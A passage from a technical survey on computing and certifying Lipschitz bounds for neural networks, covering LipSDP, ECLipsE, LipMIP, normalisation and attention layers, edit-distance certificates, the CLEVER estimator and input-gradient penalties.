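Each hidden layer adds a block of rows and columns to the matrix. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but much less scalable than the product of norms. One remedy is to cut the network into pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP and multiply the results. This gives a valid bound but ignores alignment across the cuts. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation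 of Deep Neural Networks*, save time without losing accuracy. Only neighbouring layers interact in the matrix, so most of its blocks are zero, which lets them split the one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones.

### Working layer by layer

ECLipsE, which Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, goes further and handles one layer at a time. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend it to more activation functions and to local constants. Both versions use the fact that LipSDP's large matrix is positive definite exactly when each matrix in a sequence of small ones is. With slopes between 0 and 1, the sequence starts from $M_0 = I$ and continues with

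$$M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14 \Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i.$$

The multipliers in $\Lambda_i$ are scaled differently from those above. Each $M_i$ contains the information from all earlier layers that is used in the calculation for the next layer. For a network with $K$ linear layers, the final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_K M_{K-1}^{-1} W_K^\top$.

Splitting the matrix does not loosen the bound, but choosing the multipliers one layer at a time can. ECLipsE chooses each $\Lambda_i$ without using any weight matrix beyond the next one, while LipSDP optimises all of them together. Any choice that keeps every $M_i$ positive definite gives a valid upper bound. ECLipsE's running time grows linearly with depth. Its fastest version uses a single multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, so it needs no solver. For the network that triples different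 coordinates, the formula gives a bound of 6.55, compared with 5 for the best single multiplier.

The local version bounds how far each unit's input can move when the network's input stays within a ball around a given point. This distance is at most the ball's radius times a Lipschitz bound for that unit, which comes from the earlier layers' matrices. The resulting range narrows the bounds on the unit's slope. A ReLU whose input can't cross zero has a slope of exactly 0 or 1, and a sigmoid whose input stays far from zero has a slope close to 0. The calculation for the next layer uses these tighter bounds.

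Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs:

- On networks of 5 to 25 layers with a limit of ten minutes, SeqLip produced no result even for 5 layers of 40 units. LipSDP gave some of the tightest bounds, but its running time rose steeply with depth.
- On networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 units each, the full LipSDP exceeded the limit of an hour. They had to cut the networks into ten-layer pieces and process them on three cores. The most accurate ECLipsE-Gen-Local variant handled whole networks on one core in broadly similar time.
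- The formula-based versions took almost no time at any size.

In one of the large networks, the local bound was more than $10^7$ times smaller than LipSDP-Neuron's, and in another it was more than $10^9$ times smaller. The local bound covers only a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP-Neuron's covers the whole input space, so much of the gain may come from the smaller region rather than the better algorithm.

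A more informative test used a random network with 30 layers of 128 units. Its product bound was about $3 \times 10^{10}$, while its gradient norm at the chosen input was 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the local upper bound fell to nearly 0.0015. A gradient norm is a lower bound on the local constant, so in a small enough ball the two bounds determine the constant almost exactly.

The gain was smaller on a trained classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 units. The product bound was 236, and the local bounds gave certified radii 6.14 times larger on average. Training had penalised large derivatives, which probably helped both methods.

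### Exact computation

Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, LipMIP, turns the search for the largest gradient into a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. LipMIP has one such variable, $a$, for each ReLU that might switch within the region. If the unit's input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraints

$$l(1-a) \le v \le u a$$

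force $a = 1$ when $v$ is positive and $a = 0$ when it is negative. When the chain rule runs backwards through the unit, it multiplies the incoming derivative $h$ by $a$ to give a new derivative $g$. If $|h| \le H$, four linear inequalities express this:

$$-Ha \le g \le Ha, \qquad h - H(1-a) \le g \le h + H(1-a).$$

The constraints force $g = h$ when $a = 1$ and $g = 0$ when $a = 0$. The solver then maximises the dual norm of the gradient at the input. Linear constraints can describe the 1-norm and the maximum norm but not the Euclidean norm, so LipMIP covers perturbations measured in the first two.

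Because the variables depend on an actual input, LipMIP rules out combinations of active units that LipSDP allows. For the network $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x-0.1)$, no input makes both units active, so LipMIP returns the true constant of 1. LipSDP ignores the biases and returns 2. Without the shift of 0.1, the network is not in general position, and LipMIP would also return 2, because its constraints allow $a = 1$ for both units at $x = 0$.

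Huang and colleagues describe mixed-integer and semidefinite methods as typically suitable only for small networks. But a mixed-integer solver keeps an upper bound on the constant as it runs, so stopping it early still gives a valid one.

Splitting the region can also tighten the local bounds that take less computation. On a convex region, the Lipschitz constant is the larger of the constants on its two halves, because any segment that crosses the cut can be divided there. For the ten blocks on the interval from $-0.4$ to $0.4$, cutting at zero leaves one inactive ReLU per block on each side, and the bound drops from 1,024 to the exact value of 1. *LipBaB* computes exact constants by repeated splitting. Han and Kim (2025) write in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* that a 2022 method combining splitting with layer-by-layer bounds on the Jacobian comes close to mixed-integer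 accuracy on larger networks. They also list the CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues among methods that compute upper bounds, but CLEVER estimates the constant from sampled gradients, and the estimate can be too low.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the size of the network and on whether one constant has to serve for all inputs.

| Task | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Small network, perturbations in the 1-norm or maximum norm | LipMIP |
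| Shallow dense network, one global Euclidean constant | LipSDP-Neuron |
| Deep dense network of about a hundred units per layer, global constant | ECLipsE |
| The same network, certificates for particular inputs | ECLipsE-Gen-Local |
| Large convolutional network, global constant | Product of norms from Gram iteration |
| Large convolutional network, certificates for particular inputs | The same product, then reduced matrices for inputs it fails to certify |

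A global constant suits a system that has to certify many inputs quickly. Local bounds make more sense for a limited test set, or for inputs where the global bound fails to certify robustness and no attack succeeds.

Any of these methods can bound the difference between the scores of classes $c$ and $j$, rather than the whole score vector, if the weight matrix of a linear last layer is replaced by the single row $w_c - w_j$. For perturbations measured in the maximum norm, a Euclidean constant must be multiplied by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

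Before running a slower method, it helps to compare the current upper bound with the largest gradient norm that a quick search can find in the same region. The true constant lies between them. If the two are within a factor of 2, a better algorithm can at most double the certified radius derived from this constant. If twice the current radius is still too small to be useful, the remaining options are a smaller region, randomized smoothing or a different network.

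## Normalisation layers and attention

The bounds in the previous section combine the Lipschitz constants of individual layers, so each layer needs a finite one. Normalisation layers and attention, which most modern networks contain, may not have one. A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, so it can greatly amplify tiny differences when the input is nearly constant. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its sensitivity grows with the magnitude of the input. Both are Lipschitz under suitable restrictions, but their constants can still be too large to certify any robustness.

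### Batch normalisation with fixed statistics

During training, batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift. A deployed network normally replaces the batch's mean and variance with averages recorded during training, so the layer multiplies each feature by a fixed number, $\gamma/\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, and adds another, where $v$ is the recorded variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

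This map is affine, and its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value among these multipliers. With $\gamma = 1$, $v = 0.0001$ and the common choice $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the multiplier is about 95.

It is best to merge the normalisation layer with the linear layer before it and compute a single norm. Suppose the linear layer multiplies one feature by 0.1 and leaves another alone, and the normalisation layer multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1. The separate norms are 1 and 10, so the product bound is 10, but the merged map leaves both features unchanged and has Lipschitz constant 1.

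### Batch normalisation on a whole batch

When normalisation uses batch statistics, the scores for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the network is a map on whole batches. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of this map can grow exponentially with depth. They study a network without activation functions and write the batch as a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances, and then divides each column by its length. For every depth $m$, some choice of orthogonal weights gives a Lipschitz constant of at least $Ce^{\gamma m}$, where $C$ and $\gamma$ are positive and don't depend on $m$.

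Two inputs with two features are enough to see the mechanism. Let the inputs be $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so that both columns of the matrix are $(1,0)$. Now change the second input to $(0,\theta)$ for a tiny $\theta$, which turns the second column by an angle of about $\theta$. Let every layer rotate the features by 30 degrees, replacing columns $u_1$ and $u_2$ with

$$0.87u_1 + 0.5u_2 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.87u_2 - 0.5u_1.$$

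The new columns have lengths of about 1.37 and 0.37, and the angle between them is about $2\theta$. Normalising restores their lengths to 1 but keeps the angle, so each later layer doubles it again. If $\theta$ is $10^{-7}$ radians, the angle is about 0.1 radians after 20 layers, while the columns of the original batch stay parallel. The network amplifies the difference between the batches more than a million times, although no column is ever close to zero.

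The general proof again pairs a batch whose columns are linearly dependent with a full-rank batch exponentially close to it. Rotating and rescaling columns cannot raise a matrix's rank, so the first batch stays rank-deficient. With suitable weights, the columns of the second batch spread out by a fixed factor per layer until they are nearly perpendicular. The second batch's distance from any rank-deficient matrix is at least its smallest singular value, which by that point no longer depends on the depth.

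Soleymani and colleagues also add a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs, so an exponentially small perturbation flips a prediction that had a fixed margin. The result still holds if the layers subtract the batch mean. It also holds with ReLUs, but only because the construction adds 2 to every normalised value, which keeps all the ReLUs active.

The theorem describes the worst case, with weights chosen to produce it. When Soleymani and colleagues compared random pairs of nearby batches in a two-feature network, the amplification stayed almost constant as depth increased, even at the 95th percentile.

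The theorem also does not cover a deployed network with fixed statistics, whose Lipschitz constant may be small or large. With the column lengths fixed at 1.37 and 0.37, each layer of the two-feature network above becomes a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2, and 20 layers still amplify some changes more than a million times. But the layers are now affine maps, so the methods of the previous section can bound the constant.

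### Does rank explain the sensitivity of trained networks?

Soleymani and colleagues predict that noise which raises the rank of an image's pixel matrix should do more damage than noise which doesn't. They tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain greyscale images of digits and clothes, and a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. All of these networks used batch normalisation. The comparison covered four kinds of noise with the same total energy:

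- independent noise in every pixel, which raises the rank;
- one random offset per row;
- one random offset per column;
- noise in the image's singular values only, which keeps the image within its original row and column spaces.

Noise in the singular values did the least damage to accuracy, confidence and margins. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, matched networks without batch normalisation typically lost accuracy gradually as noise increased, while networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate at first and then lost accuracy sharply.

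These results are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The matrix in the theorem has a row for each input in a batch, whereas the experiments concern the pixel matrix of one image. Row and column offsets also caused early failures, although they often left measures of rank unchanged or lowered them. For digits, a simpler explanation may be that noise in the singular values leaves the blank rows and columns around the digit blank.

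### Layer normalisation near zero variance

Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance over the features of a single input or, in a language model, of a single token (a word or part of a word, represented as a vector). It therefore has no batch statistics to fix after training. Without the constant $\epsilon$ that is added to the variance, the layer maps a token with two features, $(a,b)$, to $(1,-1)$ if $a > b$ and to $(-1,1)$ if $a < b$. The output jumps at $a = b$, where the variance is zero, so the layer without $\epsilon$ has no Lipschitz constant.

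With $\epsilon$, the Lipschitz constant is finite but can be as large as $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is 316 for $\epsilon = 0.00001$. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on model distillation, applies the same reasoning to RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. A transformer usually has two normalisation layers per block, so the 24 factors in a 12-block transformer can alone multiply to $10^{60}$.

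A local bound can be far smaller than the global one. If a token has $d$ features with standard deviation $s$, the normalisation layer's gain is at most $1/s$ at that token, and at most $1/(s - r/\sqrt d)$ within a Euclidean distance $r < s\sqrt d$ of it. For a token with 768 features and $s = 1$, allowing perturbations of length up to 1 raises the bound from 1 to about 1.04.

### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

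Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, written as rows, one attention head computes

$$y_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, x_j W_V, \qquad P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right).$$

The weights $P_{ij}$ add up to 1 over $j$, the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned, and $d_K$ is the number of columns of $W_K$.

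Take three one-dimensional tokens $t$, $s$ and $-s$, and set all the learned weights to 1. The output for the first token is

$$y_1 = \frac{t e^{t^2} + s e^{ts} - s e^{-ts}}{e^{t^2} + e^{ts} + e^{-ts}}.$$

At $t = 0$ the numerator is 0 with derivative $1 + 2s^2$, and the denominator is 3, so

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial t} = \frac{1 + 2s^2}{3}.$$

The derivative of the output with respect to $t$ at $t = 0$ is 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. At $t = 0$ the three tokens have equal weight. Moving $t$ slightly shifts weight towards one of the distant tokens, and the output changes faster the farther apart they are. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove the general result in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. When $x_i = 0$, the Jacobian contains a multiple of the variance of the tokens, which is unbounded.

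Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant because its scores are products of inputs and the softmax then weights vectors of unbounded size. The softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of $1/2$ in the Euclidean norm. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) extends this constant to every $p$-norm and reports measured ratios of 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2 and 0.4995 on those from Qwen-3.

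### Bounded inputs

Attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. Luo and colleagues quote a bound that Castin and colleagues proved in 2024. If no token is longer than $R$, then

$$L \le \sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2 \sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\, R^4 (4n + 1) + n}, \qquad A = \frac{W_Q W_K^\top}{\sqrt{d_K}}.$$

After RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1, a token with 768 features has length at most $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. For 1,000 such tokens, $d_K = 64$ and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the bound for a single head is about 10,500. It grows with the square of the token length and the square root of the number of tokens.

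A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues, also in the survey, uses the attention weights at a given input. Its input-dependent term is small when each token gives nearly all its weight to one token, because the softmax output then barely changes with small changes in the attention scores. But the bound covers the derivative only at that input, so it cannot certify a radius.

### Distance-based attention and later designs

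Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance $-\|x_i W_Q - x_j W_K\|_2^2$. This makes attention Lipschitz if $W_Q = W_K$ and the output passes through one extra matrix built from $W_Q$, but not for arbitrary weights. The attention weights between distant tokens are then exponentially small. In the three-token example, using $-(x_i - x_j)^2$ as the score keeps the derivative at $t = 0$ below 1.65 for every $s$.

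Their Euclidean bound grows roughly like $\sqrt n \log n$ with the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and one head of size 64, with weight matrices of norm 1, it is about 74 however large the inputs are. Part of the improvement from 10,500 to 74 comes from the extra matrix, which shrinks the output by at least a factor of 8. *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that the restriction $W_Q = W_K$ makes the model perform worse.

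*LipsFormer* instead divides queries, keys and values (the vectors $x_iW_Q$, $x_jW_K$ and $x_jW_V$) by their lengths, with a small constant to prevent division by zero. It also replaces layer normalisation with a layer that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Finally, it multiplies each residual branch by a small weight. Without such weights, 24 branches that each have constant $\kappa = 5$ give a bound of $6^{24}$, or about $5 \times 10^{18}$. With a weight of $1/M$ on each of $M$ branches, the bound is

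$$\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{M}\right)^M \le e^\kappa,$$

which is 148 for $\kappa = 5$ at any depth.

That still leaves $\kappa$ to control. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer does not constrain its weight matrices during training. They add that its official code may set the small constant in the attention layer to zero, which would make a Lipschitz bound impossible.

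### Training transformers under an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. They removed layer normalisation, averaged each block's output with its input instead of adding them, and divided the attention scores by $d_K$ instead of $\sqrt{d_K}$. To bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, they used the weight norms to bound the size of the activations at each layer. They used those sizes to bound the Lipschitz constant of each attention layer, and combined the bounds across layers.

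On Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted 60% of the next characters correctly. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published baseline, although the baseline may not have been well tuned. On internet text, networks with 145 million parameters gave these results:

| Network | Upper bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
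| Baseline without constraints | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms capped at 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms capped at 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline therefore took a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text.

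A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless for certification. A margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about $10^{-263}$, while the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{-45}$. But the bound does not show that the network is sensitive, or that it is more sensitive than the one with a bound of $10^{110}$, because the true Lipschitz constants could be in the opposite order.

Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case, which is reasonable because their attention bounds assume much larger activations. But small activations don't imply low sensitivity. For example, $\sin(10^6 x)$ never exceeds 1, yet its slope reaches a million. A search for large gradients could show whether the network is highly sensitive anywhere.

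The bound of 10 ensures that the network's true Lipschitz constant is at most 10. If the bound is loose, the true constant is lower than required, and some of the lost accuracy may be due to how the bound is calculated rather than to the limit itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

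### What 1-Lipschitz transformers can represent

Could a transformer with a small constant be accurate in principle? Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, show that a suitable architecture can represent a large class of functions. Their attention layer takes a query $x$ and a context of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and returns

$$x - \eta \sum_j P_j A y_j, \qquad P_j \propto e^{x \cdot A y_j}.$$

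This layer takes one gradient descent step, of size $\eta$, on the convex function $\log \frac1n \sum_j e^{x \cdot A y_j}$. Its Jacobian with respect to $x$ is $I - \eta\,\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the weights $P_j$. If no $Ay_j$ is longer than $B$, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ lie between 0 and $B^2$. Choosing $\eta \le 2/B^2$ then keeps the eigenvalues of the Jacobian between $-1$ and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the query. The Jacobian still contains the variance that makes ordinary attention so sensitive, but the step size limits its effect.

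Stacks of these layers, alternating with similar feedforward layers, can approximate any function on a bounded domain that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context for a given $C$. This existence result holds for any number of tokens, but it doesn't limit the size of the network or provide a method for finding the weights. The architecture guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant in the context is finite, and its value depends on the domain and the depth. An attacker who can change the context may therefore be able to change the output far more than the query bound suggests.

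### Certificates measured in edits to text

The transformer bounds above use distances between token vectors, but attacks on text classifiers change characters or words. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, bound the Lipschitz constant of convolutional text classifiers with respect to this distance.

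The inner layers work with sequences of vectors, so they need a matching distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its norm and replacing one vector with another costs the norm of their difference. The distance is the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into the other. The bound on the difference between the scores of classes $c$ and $j$ is then a product of three kinds of factor:

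- for the layer that turns characters into vectors, the larger of the longest vector's norm and the greatest distance between two vectors;
- for each convolution, the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the filter;
- for the output layer, the dual norm of $w_c - w_j$, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

The network sums the vectors at all positions before the output layer. By the triangle inequality, this sum changes by at most the ERP distance, so summing adds no further factor. Barring ties, the certified number of edits is the smallest ratio of lead to bound, rounded down. For example, a ratio of 2.25 certifies two edits.

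On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, the method certified correct predictions for 38.80% of test articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. It needs one run of the network per article and is at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. But its accuracy is low. The four categories are equally common, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has 25% certified accuracy for any number of edits, more than the method achieves against two.

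*CERT-ED* (2024) obtains edit-distance certificates by smoothing instead. It randomly deletes each token with probability $p$ and uses the base classifier's class probabilities on the shortened texts as scores. If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, the deletions remove all of them with probability $p^r$, leaving the same text as without the attack. Each class's probability can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$, and the lead of one class over another by at most twice that. With $p = 0.9$ and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, five replacements cannot change the prediction.

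This works for any base classifier, including a transformer with no Lipschitz constant. As with Gaussian smoothing, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

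## Gradient norms at data points: estimates and training penalties

Computing the gradient of a score at one input takes a single backward pass, even in networks too large for the tighter bounding methods. Researchers use these gradients to estimate local Lipschitz constants at sampled inputs and to train networks to have small gradients at the training images. Neither practice gives a guarantee, because the gradient may be much larger at an input that nobody checked. Still, some networks trained this way withstand strong attacks, and they take less computation to train than the usual alternative.

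### Estimating a local constant with CLEVER

Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) to estimate a certified radius for networks of any size. For a predicted class $c$ and a rival class $j$, it estimates the Lipschitz constant of $g = F_c - F_j$ near an image $x$. This constant equals the largest norm of the gradient of $g$ in that region. The procedure has five steps.

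1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius $R = 5$ around $x$.
2. Compute the dual norm of $\nabla g$ at each point and keep the largest value.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper end point $a$ as the estimate of the constant.
5. Return $g(x)/a$, or $R$ if that is smaller.

This procedure requires 512,000 gradients for each pair of image and rival class. Repeating it for every rival class and taking the smallest result gives a score that covers them all.

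Step 4 relies on extreme value theory. If the largest of many independent draws has a limiting distribution after suitable shifting and rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit:

$$P(\text{maximum} \le y) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c'}\right) \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

where $b$ and $c'$ set the scale and shape. Weng and colleagues chose this family because the gradient norms of a Lipschitz function are bounded. The fitted $a$ lies above every sampled norm, so the method extrapolates beyond the samples. It can still fall short of the true constant.

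For almost every image, a goodness-of-fit test didn't reject the reverse Weibull distribution. But a good fit to the sampled maxima gives little information about rare gradients that are much larger. The theory also doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks. Their gradient takes only finitely many values, so the maxima eventually repeat one value instead of approaching a smooth distribution.

Another weakness of the sampling is that it almost never picks points near the centre of the ball in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions 99.8% of the volume of a Euclidean ball of radius 5 lies more than 4.99 from the centre. Nearly all the sampled images are therefore very noisy, whereas attacks on one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the study needed perturbations averaging less than 1 in size.

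Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the perturbations found by an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published in 2017. These are the Euclidean results for three ImageNet networks and randomly chosen target classes:

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average attack distance | Images where the score exceeds the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
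| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |

A score that exceeds the attack distance is not a lower bound. For three of the eight smaller networks, even the average score exceeded the average attack distance for at least one choice of target class. One network for handwritten digits had an average score of 2.565 for random targets and an average attack distance of 1.923.

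CLEVER still improved greatly on a 1996 method that estimates the constant from slopes between pairs of sampled points. For one CIFAR-10 network, the older method gave a score of 2.497, CLEVER gave 0.146, and the attack needed a perturbation of 0.372. The slope between two random points depends only on the gradient's component along the line joining them, which in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 1/55 of the gradient's length.

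### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function, which rounds each pixel up to a multiple of $1/255$, in front of an ordinary network. The combined system's gradient is zero at almost every input, so CLEVER would treat it as constant, although it is about as easy to fool as the original network.

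CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz function, and a staircase isn't Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. A ramp that takes up a fraction $w$ of each step has slope $1/w$. For a 784-pixel image and $w = 10^{-10}$, the chance that any pixel in any of the 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is only about 4%, so CLEVER would usually miss slopes ten billion times steeper than those of the network alone.

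He also warned about rounding errors. A sigmoid with a very large input has a gradient so small that the computer may store it as zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, gave three answers. CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax at the output doesn't affect it. It samples many points around the image, so some are likely to fall outside a small flat region. For a layer such as rounding, they use backward pass differentiable approximation, which applies the rounding when computing the scores but treats it as the identity when computing the gradient.

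The masking layers did not inflate the score in a test on an ImageNet network with 121 layers. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without any transformation, 0.262 when the system reduced each colour channel to 3 bits, and 0.278 when it compressed the image as a JPEG.

This reply addresses the staircase example but not the general objection. The technique works only if someone knows which layer hides the gradient and can supply a smooth replacement, and Goodfellow had already granted that an informed user might get reasonable estimates. A network without such a layer can also have steep regions that are too small for random sampling to find. Inception-v3 had no added rounding layer, yet its score was too high for 23% of the images. An attack that needs perturbations far larger than the CLEVER score may be weak, but the score can't serve as a certified radius.

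### How much a small perturbation can raise the loss

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss $\ell(x) = -\log s_y(x)$, where $s_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class $y$. For a small perturbation,

$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x) \cdot \delta.$$

By the definition of the dual norm, the largest increase over all perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ is about

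$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*.$$

If we measure perturbations in the maximum norm, the worst $\delta$ moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its partial derivative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the standard single-step attack. Suppose an image has 3,072 numbers, each partial derivative is $0.001$ or $-0.001$, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The attack raises the loss by about 0.031. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in loss is 0.00055.

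Adversarial training adds such perturbed images to the training data. With equal weight on the original and the perturbed image, the single-step version minimises

$$\tfrac12 \ell(x) + \tfrac12 \ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1.$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, adversarial training has the same effect as an input gradient penalty. Implementations normally hold the perturbation $\delta$ fixed while updating the weights. This makes no difference to first order, because $\delta$ already maximises $\nabla\ell \cdot \delta$, so small changes in the best $\delta$ barely affect the maximum.

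Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the approximation by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and strengths. Gradient penalties, single-step adversarial training and training against a seven-step attack all gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The average gradient norm predicted a network's vulnerability regardless of how it had been trained. However, a first-order approximation is most accurate for small changes, and their test attack changed pixels by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, about a sixth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

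### Penalties on the loss and on the scores

In 1992, two decades before the work on adversarial examples in deep networks, Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun proposed a penalty on the input gradient to improve accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation. One backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and another differentiates the squared length of that gradient with respect to the weights.

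Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested it as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimising

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_2^2.$$

Ross and Doshi-Velez used three sets of small images showing digits, house numbers and letters. The penalised networks resisted perturbations designed to fool other networks, often better than adversarially trained ones when the perturbations were large. They did worse against perturbations designed for them. The experiments measured accuracy only under single-step attacks, so they don't show how the networks would fare against a strong attack.

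The square in this penalty also has an interpretation in terms of attacks, which Finlay and Oberman (2019) give in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. Suppose an attacker may move the input any distance $t$, but $t^2/(2\lambda)$ is subtracted from the resulting increase in loss. To first order, the net gain is $t\,\|\nabla\ell\|_* - t^2/(2\lambda)$, which is largest at $t = \lambda\|\nabla\ell\|_*$, where it equals $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla\ell\|_*^2$. If the attacker instead has a fixed limit on distance, the maximum gain is proportional to the norm rather than its square.

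The cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko uses gradients of the class scores instead of the gradient of the loss. It averages the squared Euclidean length of $\nabla F_i - \nabla F_j$, which the pairwise certificate also uses, over the training images and all pairs of classes. Hein and Andriushchenko report that the penalty made kernel classifiers and neural networks more robust, with little or no drop in accuracy.

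In the comparison by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a worse trade-off than penalties on the loss gradient when the penalties were strong, possibly because it weights every pair of classes equally, even when both classes are implausible for the image. The loss gradient gives most weight to rival classes with high predicted probability.

### Larger images and unseen images

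If a score is a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values, the weights are usually initialized at random with variance about $1/d$, which keeps the size of the output stable. The Euclidean norm of the gradient is then about 1 for any $d$, but its 1-norm is about $0.8\sqrt d$, which is 22 for a 784-pixel digit and 310 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values. An attack that changes each pixel value by a fixed amount therefore has a larger effect on a larger image.

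Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same $\sqrt d$ growth for randomly initialised ReLU networks, almost regardless of their architecture. To test whether it persists after training, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The average 1-norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, while accuracy stayed the same.

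The enlarged images contain no new information. A network that averaged the copies of each pixel before classifying the image would have the same 1-norm at every size, so the growth comes from what the networks learn, not from the task. Strong adversarial training largely removed this growth.

They also found that during training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A penalty acts only on the training images, so its final value can make the network look more robust than it is on new data. Reported gradient norms should therefore come from held-out images.

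### Why confident predictions have small loss gradients

The loss gradient depends on the network's confidence as well as on the gradients of its scores. For the cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla \ell(x) = \sum_{k \ne y} s_k(x)\,\big(\nabla F_k(x) - \nabla F_y(x)\big).$$

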